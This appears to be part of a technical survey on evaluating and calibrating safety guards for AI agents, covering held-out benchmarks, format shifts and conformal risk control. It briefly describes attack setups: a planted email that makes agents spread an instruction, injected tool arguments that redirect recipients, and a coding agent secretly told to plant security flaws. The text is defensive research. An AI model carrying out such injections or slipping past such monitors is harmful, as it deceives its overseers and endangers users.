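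Detecting a violation is also easier than naming the rule it breaks. When Bei and colleagues gave the guard only descriptions of the 20 policies in the Aegis 2.0 dataset, detection reached 92% of its level with full training, but the guard scored only 0.271 out of 1 at identifying which policy was violated. Someone who has to explain to a customer why the guard blocked an action would need labelled examples first.

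In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings of "unseen", including a new log format, a new policy and a new kind of harm. They rewrote 1,000 public safety cases as conversations and as records of one or more agents at work, then trained a small guard, UniGuard, to treat all versions of a case alike. The table gives UniGuard's F1, in percent, on three benchmarks outside its training data, alongside the best result from an open guard built for that kind of input.

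| Benchmark | What is new | Before this training | UniGuard | Specialised guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Format of the agent records | 9.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Policies for agents | 4.3 | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| DynaBench | User-defined policies | 56.7 | 74.9 | 75.5 |

Testing a specialised guard on one benchmark is not enough. PolicyGuard-4B scores 87.6 on its own benchmark but 7.1 on ATBench. UniGuard's scores are more even across benchmarks, but a guard that raises too many alarms can still get a misleadingly high F1. If half of ATBench's records were unsafe, a guard that flagged every record would get an F1 of 66.7.

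In another experiment, Pham and colleagues added training data based on PolicyGuardBench's training policies. UniGuard's score on that benchmark rose by 5.5 points, but its score on DynaBench, another policy benchmark, rose by only 0.4. A developer who tested only on a split of PolicyGuardBench would have seen just the 5.5-point gain and might have concluded that the guard had become better at following policies in general.

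UniGuard also directly tests whether a threshold carries over. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold on development cases so that the guard would decide at least 80% of them itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the three unseen benchmarks, the full version decided 73% to 78% of cases, while a version trained without their confidence objective decided only 34% to 42%. The development cases came from the same synthetic data as the training cases, so they did not reflect the shift to the unseen benchmarks.

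These results cover new formats and policies for broadly familiar harms. UniGuard's training data already included synthetic agent records, so ATBench was a new format for a familiar type of input. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new safety domains or tools.

### An unseen benchmark

Moving to a different benchmark changes the tools, tasks and workflows together. Li and colleagues tuned EvoSafeHarness on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, and then ran the frozen harness on AgentDyn. AgentDyn adds shopping, GitHub and daily-life tools, as well as harmless third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow, so a defence can't succeed by making the agent ignore all third-party instructions. The table shows percentages averaged over three models.

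| Defence | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 73.3 | 27.4 | 12.8 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 74.6 | 38.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Progent | 75.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The harness kept its protection without losing utility. With Progent, the agent completes slightly more AgentDojo tasks than without it, but on AgentDyn Progent blocks nearly all legitimate work. Testing on more AgentDojo tasks would not have revealed this problem. Li and colleagues adapted the rival defences themselves, so the adaptation may explain part of Progent's poor result on AgentDyn.

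The 0.0% is limited evidence that the defence works, because few attacks on AgentDyn succeed even without one. GLM-5.2's rate without a defence was 1.7%, so there was almost nothing to prevent. For two of the three models, every reported AgentDyn percentage is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 60 episodes per model. If so, zero successes in 60 gives a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the true attack success rate.

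AgentDyn also keeps AgentDojo's basic form of attack, so the transfer provides no evidence about harmful requests from the user. One researcher worked on both AgentDyn and EvoSafeHarness, so the harness's developers may have had AgentDyn's challenges in mind, although the search never used AgentDyn's tasks.

### The same tasks in a different format

A shortcut learned on earlier tasks can also solve held-out ones, because benchmark designers usually present all their tasks in the same way, with the same file layout, field order and wording around tool results. One example is the tag that AgentDojo puts around injected text. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about 697 US Treasury documents. When one of these documents states a unit, such as millions of dollars, a table begins on the next line 95.2% of the time. A harness that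 looks for units just above the table will also do well on held-out questions, but only while the documents keep that layout.

Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, varies the format during the search:

1. One model, the Proposer, edits the harness after studying its results on a set of tuning tasks.
2. A second model, the Challenger, looks for a format change that shrinks the new harness's advantage. Automatic checks reject any change that alters a task, its answer, the evidence for it or the scoring.
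3. If the change also shrinks the advantage on fresh tasks, it joins an archive. Later harnesses have to keep their advantage under every change in the archive.
4. At the end, CHASE picks the best harness that meets this condition and runs it on sealed "certification" tasks.

The measure behind steps 2 and 3 compares each tuned harness with the starting harness in the same format:

*gain = score of the tuned harness − score of the starting harness*

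*gain loss = gain in the original format − gain in the changed format*.

Subtracting the starting harness's score matters because a new format may make the tasks harder for any harness. If the starting and tuned harnesses both lose ten points, the gain loss is zero.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, the Challenger changed the formatting of issue descriptions and the order of fields in tool results. Zhu and colleagues ran each harness five times on 21 certification tasks. The comparison method, HarnessEvolve, checks its updates on held-out tasks but doesn't vary the format. Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

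| Harness | Original format | Changed format | Gain, original | Gain, changed | Gain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 56.19 | 57.14 | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76 | 60.95 | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62 | 67.62 | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain when the format changed, while CHASE lost almost none. But each harness had only 105 attempts per format (21 tasks, five runs each), so one attempt changes a score by 0.95 points. HarnessEvolve succeeded on 68 attempts in the original format and 64 in the new one, and those four attempts account for the whole difference between the two losses. The 95% intervals around the individual scores are roughly 30 points wide.

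The comparison also favours CHASE because, although the tasks were held out, the format change came from CHASE's own archive. A fairer test would have compared both harnesses on a format change that neither method had used.

Results on OfficeQA provide some evidence that the harness with the best score on held-out questions can be a worse choice for new documents. On 76 held-out certification questions, HarnessEvolve scored 69.3% and CHASE 68.9%, barely above the starting harness's 68.0%. On 90 questions about a different set of documents, HarnessEvolve scored 24.1%, below the starting harness's 27.0%, while CHASE scored 30.4%. The 95% interval for the difference between CHASE and HarnessEvolve on these 90 questions excludes zero.

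Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much of a gain depends on shortcuts, but it is far too loose for tests of this size. With 21 tasks and two formats, its statistical margin at 95% confidence is 129 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 3,500 tasks. The bound also assumes that combining the archived changes would remove every shortcut, which nobody can check on a real benchmark.

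All four benchmarks in the study test question answering or programming, not safety. The study's measure can also be applied to a governor if the score is the reduction in attack success.

### Harder tests and overfitting

A lower score on a changed test may only mean that the test has become harder. Zhu and colleagues made a synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, with 320 bookkeeping tasks containing shortcuts that they could later remove. Without the shortcuts, the starting harness's score fell from 81.9% to 15.2%. Nobody had tuned this harness on anything, so the fall can't be overfitting from tuning. The model may have been using the shortcuts on its own, or the tasks may be much harder without them.

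Gain loss removes a difficulty effect that is the same for every harness, but it doesn't adjust for the room left to improve. The starting harness scored 81.9% with the shortcuts, which left at most 18 points to gain, and 15.2% without them, which left 85. CHASE gained 5.3 points with the shortcuts and 23.1 without them, so its gain loss is -17.8. But it fixed a similar share of the starting harness's failures in both cases, 29% with the shortcuts and 27% without them, so most of the negative gain loss reflects the extra room. The same adjustment makes HarnessEvolve look worse, since it fixed 65% of the failures with the shortcuts and 4% without them. When the starting scores differ this much, a developer should report both measures.

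The objection applies more strongly to evaluations that generate harder cases over time. *AgenticEval* (2025), first called SafeEvalAgent, uses a group of AI agents to turn policy documents into test cases, study the results and write harder cases aimed at the weaknesses they find. On tests based on the EU AI Act, GPT-5's safety rate fell from 72.50% to 36.36% over successive rounds. The method is useful for finding failures that a fixed benchmark would miss. But the drop doesn't show that GPT-5 was overfitted to the first round, because a model with no exposure to the first-round cases could have declined just as much.

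Cases aimed at one governor also bias a comparison with another. If a generator writes cases modeled on governor A's failures, A will tend to look worse than an equally good governor B. This is selection bias in the opposite direction. A developer can avoid it by generating the cases against a third system, or by generating equal numbers against A and B and running both governors on all of them.

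A harmless format change can serve as a further control, as the spacing edit did in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit. If a governor's attack success rises as much after a spacing change as after a change to the wording around injected text, the wording is probably not the cause.

### A worked protocol for one governor

Suppose a company's assistant works in eight tool domains, each with 40 attack tasks and 40 legitimate tasks. Its developer wants to claim that the toy governor, with its penalty weight *w* and threshold *t*, will also protect the assistant when the company adds new tools. A random split of the 640 tasks can't support that claim.

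Before any tuning, the developer randomly picks three of the eight domains, for example payments, calendar and code, and holds out all data from them. The developer also reserves one family of attack templates for those three domains and removes any near-copies of it from the other five.

To make the dev split resemble the test, the developer can hold out one domain at a time. The developer fits the harm classifier on four of the five open domains, scores every pair of *w* and *t* on the fifth, and repeats this until each domain has been held out once. Among the pairs that keep utility above 75%, the developer picks the one with the lowest average attack success, then refits the classifier on all five domains. This favours settings that work in a domain the classifier has never seen.

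Everything that could affect the score should be frozen, including the governor, the judge, the version of the underlying model, the utility floor, the number of runs per task and the code that changes the format. A colleague writes this code without seeing any test results. It renames the tools, reorders the fields in their results and rewords the text around outside content. The colleague checks that the correct actions and the criteria for a successful attack stay the same.

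**Run four conditions once.** The sealed tasks run with and without the governor, in the original and the changed format. The results might look like this:

| Format | Attacks that succeed, no governor | Attacks that succeed, governor | Legitimate tasks completed, no governor | Legitimate tasks completed, governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 of 120 (30.0%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 96 of 120 (80.0%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |
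| Changed | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 24 of 120 (20.0%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 92 of 120 (76.7%) |

The governor reduces attack success by 25.0 points in the original format but only 12.5 in the changed one. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeed about equally often in both formats, so added difficulty is a poor explanation for the drop. The governor probably relies on tool names or on the wording around outside content.

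That conclusion needs a confidence interval. If the developer treats the four attack rates as independent, the loss in gain has a standard error of 7.3 points, which is too large to rule out chance. Because the same tasks run in all four conditions, it is better to calculate the loss for each task and then average the results. This removes the variation caused by some tasks being easier to attack than others.

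**The report should give each domain's results separately.** If 18 of the 24 successful attacks in the changed format were in payments, nearly half of all payments attacks succeeded, and the 20.0% average would not show this. Three domains are too few for a useful interval across domains, so the report should give all three results and state that there were only three domains. It should also give the number of settings compared during tuning, the utility in each domain, the results in both formats, and anything the sealed tasks still share with the tuning tasks, such as the judge or the program that generated them.

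If the developer then fixes the weakness in payments, the three held-out domains become development data. To support the next claim about new tools, the developer will need a domain that nobody has looked at yet.

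## Setting a safety threshold with a statistical guarantee

The protocol at the end of the previous section measures a finished governor on unseen domains, but the developer's method of choosing the threshold *t* does not limit how often the governor will fail. *Conformal risk control* uses data to choose a *t* that does limit this. It needs a *calibration set*, a further set of labelled examples that the developer has not used to fit the harm classifier or choose any other setting.

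### Choosing the threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method for any bounded measure of error, or *loss*, that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For the toy governor, the loss is 1 if a harmful action gets through and 0 if the governor blocks it. Lowering *t* blocks more actions, so it can only turn 1s into 0s. The developer proceeds as follows:

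1. Freeze the harm classifier and the penalty weight.
2. Collect *n* new harmful actions as the calibration set, and record the classifier's score for each.
3. Decide on an acceptable miss rate *α*.
4. For each possible *t*, count the harmful actions that would get through because their scores are at or below *t*. Call this number *k*.
5. Use the highest *t* for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most *α*. If there is none, block everything.

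Suppose the calibration set has 100 harmful actions and *α* is 5%. The developer can let four through, since 5/101 is 4.95%, but not five, since 6/101 is 5.94%. If the six lowest harm scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.44, the developer sets *t* just below 0.38.

The next harmful action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through, provided that it is *exchangeable* with the 100 calibration actions, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. Under this condition, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. It gets through only if its score is among the five lowest, so the chance is 5/101. The "+ 1" in the rule counts the new action. Without it, the developer would let five of the 100 calibration actions through, and the next harmful action would have a 5.94% chance of getting through.

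This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. Random scores would satisfy the same limit, but the governor would also block about 95% of legitimate actions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used the rule to limit false alarms instead of misses. False alarms stayed within the limit on two datasets of harmful chat content. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases in one dataset but fewer than 80% in the other, where the underlying classifier had not been trained for the task.

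The 5% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new actions (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). With 100 calibration actions, the true miss rate has a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and it exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. Larger sets reduce the variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a system that marks growths in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of each growth. Over 1,000 random splits, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

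A developer who wants more assurance can choose *t* so that the true miss rate is below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. If the calibration set has 100 harmful actions, *t* can then miss only one of them, instead of the four allowed under the average guarantee. The calibration set must contain at least 59 harmful actions, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

The guarantee fails if greater caution can cause harm, as when a guard blocks a car's steering command. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by assigning each threshold the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one, but this makes the system very cautious unless added caution rarely increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder correction to the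 average loss, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

### Using the calibration data twice

If the developer trained the harm classifier on the same 100 harmful actions, the classifier will tend to score them higher than new ones. The fifth-lowest score will then be too high, and more than 5% of new harmful actions will get through. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes this failure for scores fitted to the calibration data, and restores the guarantee by recalibrating on an independent split.

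A similar problem arises if the developer finds that the calibrated governor blocks too many legitimate actions and keeps drawing new calibration sets until the threshold looks better. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which someone draws 20 calibration sets and deploys the least protective result. The error rate is then systematically above the target. In the example above, keeping the most permissive of 20 thresholds would raise the average miss rate from 4.95% to nearly 10%.

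This is selection bias, which *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls *tuning bias*. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) avoids it by making every other choice on a tuning set and using the calibration data only for the final threshold. The developer can compare any number of classifiers on the tuning set without weakening the guarantee, but needs a fourth split besides training, dev and test.

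### What an overall limit allows in one domain

If payments make up 10% of the harmful actions an agent proposes, a governor that misses half of the harmful payments and nothing else has an overall miss rate of 5%. In general, an overall miss rate of at most *α* guarantees only a miss rate of at most *α*/*p* for a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of a threshold that met its overall limit but failed on one type of argument that agents pass to tools. Outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, the researchers calibrated one threshold to keep violations below 10% across all arguments. The measured violation rate was 2.9%, but the threshold let through every attacked argument that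 set a destination, such as a recipient or an account.

Their solution is to set a separate threshold for each kind of argument, which requires enough data of each kind. With *n* examples, the rule can't guarantee a rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration examples of credentials, and for most models they had too few to guarantee even a 10% limit. They pooled credentials with other high-risk arguments, but the guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials alone.

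Separate thresholds also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. On recorded runs, this share fell from 35.1% without a defence to 9.9% when the system rejected every call with a flagged argument, and to 25.2% when it replaced flagged values with trusted ones.

Rahman and colleagues also calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four domains and tested on the fourth. With frozen thresholds, violations stayed below the 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and domain. They stayed below it in 12 combinations with a single conformal threshold for all arguments, and in 19 with separate thresholds set without the conformal rule. The result is encouraging, but no guarantee covers it, because arguments from a new domain are not exchangeable with those from the other three.

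### A penalty weight that adjusts during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, calibrate a penalty weight while the agent is running. Their system picks the action with the highest value of

*U(a) − λ · Δ(a)*,

which has the same form as the toy governor's score. *U* is the agent's own rating of the action. *Δ* measures how differently a group of weaker "overseer" models rate that action and a cautious baseline action. After each step, the system observes the loss and updates the weight:

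*new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)*.

With a target *α* of 10% and a step size *η* of 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight *λ* by 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation.

This method, *conformal decision theory*, differs from conformal risk control in needing neither a calibration set nor exchangeable data. Its limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen, but the baseline action must always be safe and the system must learn the loss after every step. Starting from *λ* = 0, the average loss over *T* steps is at most

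*α + (λ̄/η + 1) / T*,

where *λ̄* is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. If *λ̄* is 1 and *η* is 0.1, the limit after 100 steps is 11 points above the target. After 1,000 steps, it is 1.1 points above.

Overman and Bayati tested the system on two of the MACHIAVELLI games, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting. Rewards are not comparable between games.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*, violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*, reward | *Pendragon Rising*, violations | *Pendragon Rising*, reward |
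|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rate ended within about three percentage points of the target in both games, but the update rule largely forces this result. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals *α* plus the total change in *λ* divided by *ηT*, so even poor overseers would produce a rate near the target in a long enough run. The reward better indicates whether the overseers help. With a 15% target, the agent kept all of its reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but lost about a fifth of it in *Pendragon Rising*.

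The results from *Pendragon Rising* show that the tuning procedure works again when it gets feedback from a new game. They don't show that a tuned weight carries over from one game to another, because *λ* started at zero in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and, in separate calls, provided the feedback by counting violations. The baseline was the action with the lowest count, so its rate was 0.0% by definition.

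### A text-similarity guard on new templates

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows what can happen to a carefully calibrated threshold when the legitimate cases change. The study tests DonkeyRail, a guard meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. DonkeyRail raises an alarm when an agent's reply is too similar to the records that agent has read. In the experiment, a planted email told an agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. An attack counted as successful if the next two agents both added seven to their own new ticket numbers.

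Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models and set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest similarity score. At most three of each model's 192 replies could then cause an alarm, a rate below 2%. By the ranking argument above, an exchangeable new reply would have at most a 4/193 chance of a false alarm, or 2.1%. Xiao then tested the guard on 192 replies per model to requests built from new templates, with source records in new formats.

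| Model that wrote the replies | Threshold | False alarms | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Default | 70 of 192 (36.5%) | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Calibrated | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Default | 98 of 192 (51.0%) | no attack succeeded |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Calibrated | 69 of 192 (35.9%) | no attack succeeded |

The false-alarm rate was about four times the intended maximum for one model and 18 times for the other, although none of the calibration replies had caused an alarm. The test replies came from only 24 templates, so one awkward template could add eight false alarms, but that can't plausibly explain 69 false alarms. Because the templates and record formats changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

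Recall, the share of successful attacks that the guard caught, fell from 58% to 5%. Half of the legitimate requests asked the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template, and the agent's replies to these requests resembled their sources more closely than most attacks did. Any threshold high enough to let those replies through also lets most attacks through.

In an earlier experiment, Xiao used the same templates for calibration and testing. The calibrated guard had no false alarms in 192 replies, but it caught none of the 13 successful attacks. A developer who checked only for false alarms on the calibration templates would have missed this failure.

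### Whole families held out in DNA screening

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a system that flags synthetic DNA orders for expert review. The data consists of 200 hazardous and 400 harmless items. In each of ten rounds, Hasan held out a different family of related hazards and split the remaining data into 70% for training and 30% for calibration. The calibration set contained between 51 and 58 hazards in each round, and the target miss rate was 5%.

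The system combines three scores, two of which measure similarity to a reference set of known hazards. If Hasan had computed those two scores once for the whole dataset, the reference set would have included the held-out family, and its members would have looked suspicious because they resembled each other. Hasan therefore recomputed both scores in every round, using only the training hazards as the reference. Information about the held-out family can still affect the third score, which comes from a panel of language models. Their prompt names some example hazards, and Hasan acknowledges that these can belong to the held-out family.

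A new family isn't exchangeable with the calibration data, so the limit on the expected miss rate needs an extra term:

*expected miss rate ≤ α + TV*.

*TV* is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the miss rate is 5% under the calibration distribution and *TV* is 0.19, the miss rate under the new distribution is at most 24%. Hasan compared histograms of the calibration and test scores and estimated *TV* at 0.19 to 0.44, which gives upper limits on the miss rate of 24% to 49%.

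The measured results were much better than these limits. The system missed none of the 138 held-out hazards and wrongly flagged only one of 276 harmless items. But counted by family, a clean record on ten families still leaves a 95% upper limit of 26% on the share of families where the system would fail, even if the ten were a random sample. Hasan notes that the histogram estimate is rough and isn't an upper bound on the true distance. It also requires scores from the new family, so nobody can calculate it before the new cases arrive.

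The size of the calibration set also limits how low a miss rate the rule can guarantee. With about 55 calibration hazards, it can't guarantee a rate below 1.8%, however good the scores are. Guaranteeing 0.1% would require 999 hazards.

### Recalibrating after a change

The exchangeability assumption is easily violated when testing agents. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists several causes, including hand-picked test cases, updates to the agent after calibration, and adversaries who choose their inputs after seeing the calibration data. The error rate can then rise well above the target. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) ran conformal risk control with a 5% target on mathematics questions ordered so that their difficulty shifted over time. In two of these orderings, the error rate exceeded the target in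 all ten runs, at 5.4% for one and 14.6% for the other.

If the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to weight the old calibration data to match. Otherwise, the developer has to collect labelled cases from the new environment and choose the threshold again. If 1% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, the developer would have to label about 10,000 actions to find 100 harmful ones. Setting separate thresholds for eight domains would require 100 harmful actions from each.

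Recalibration brings the error rate back under the limit but doesn't improve the scorer. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks whose wording no longer appeared in the text the agent had read. A threshold set on the original attacks and left unchanged let through 4.8% of destination arguments on average, and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibration cut the average to 0.04%, but the similarity score was now almost useless, so the system had to block or alter 84% of legitimate arguments.

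Each recalibration also uses up data, because the developer can't set the next threshold with cases already used to improve the classifier. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) compares using new cases at every stage with reusing one set in a system with several calibration stages. Using new cases requires enough for all the stages combined. Reusing one set requires only enough for the strictest stage, but the guarantee can fail if the developer fits a later score to cases that an earlier stage used.

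Overman and Bayati's method needs no stock of calibration data. In one test, a coding agent received secret instructions to plant a security flaw in 20% of tasks, then in 80% of the next hundred. With a 5% target, the method accepted flawed code in 6.1% of those hundred tasks. A majority vote of the same overseers, with a threshold refitted to all past results, accepted it in 18.2%. But the method requires checking whether each accepted action was harmful, and it learns from harm that has already happened. A 5% target over 1,000 actions allows about 50 harmful ones, and Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.
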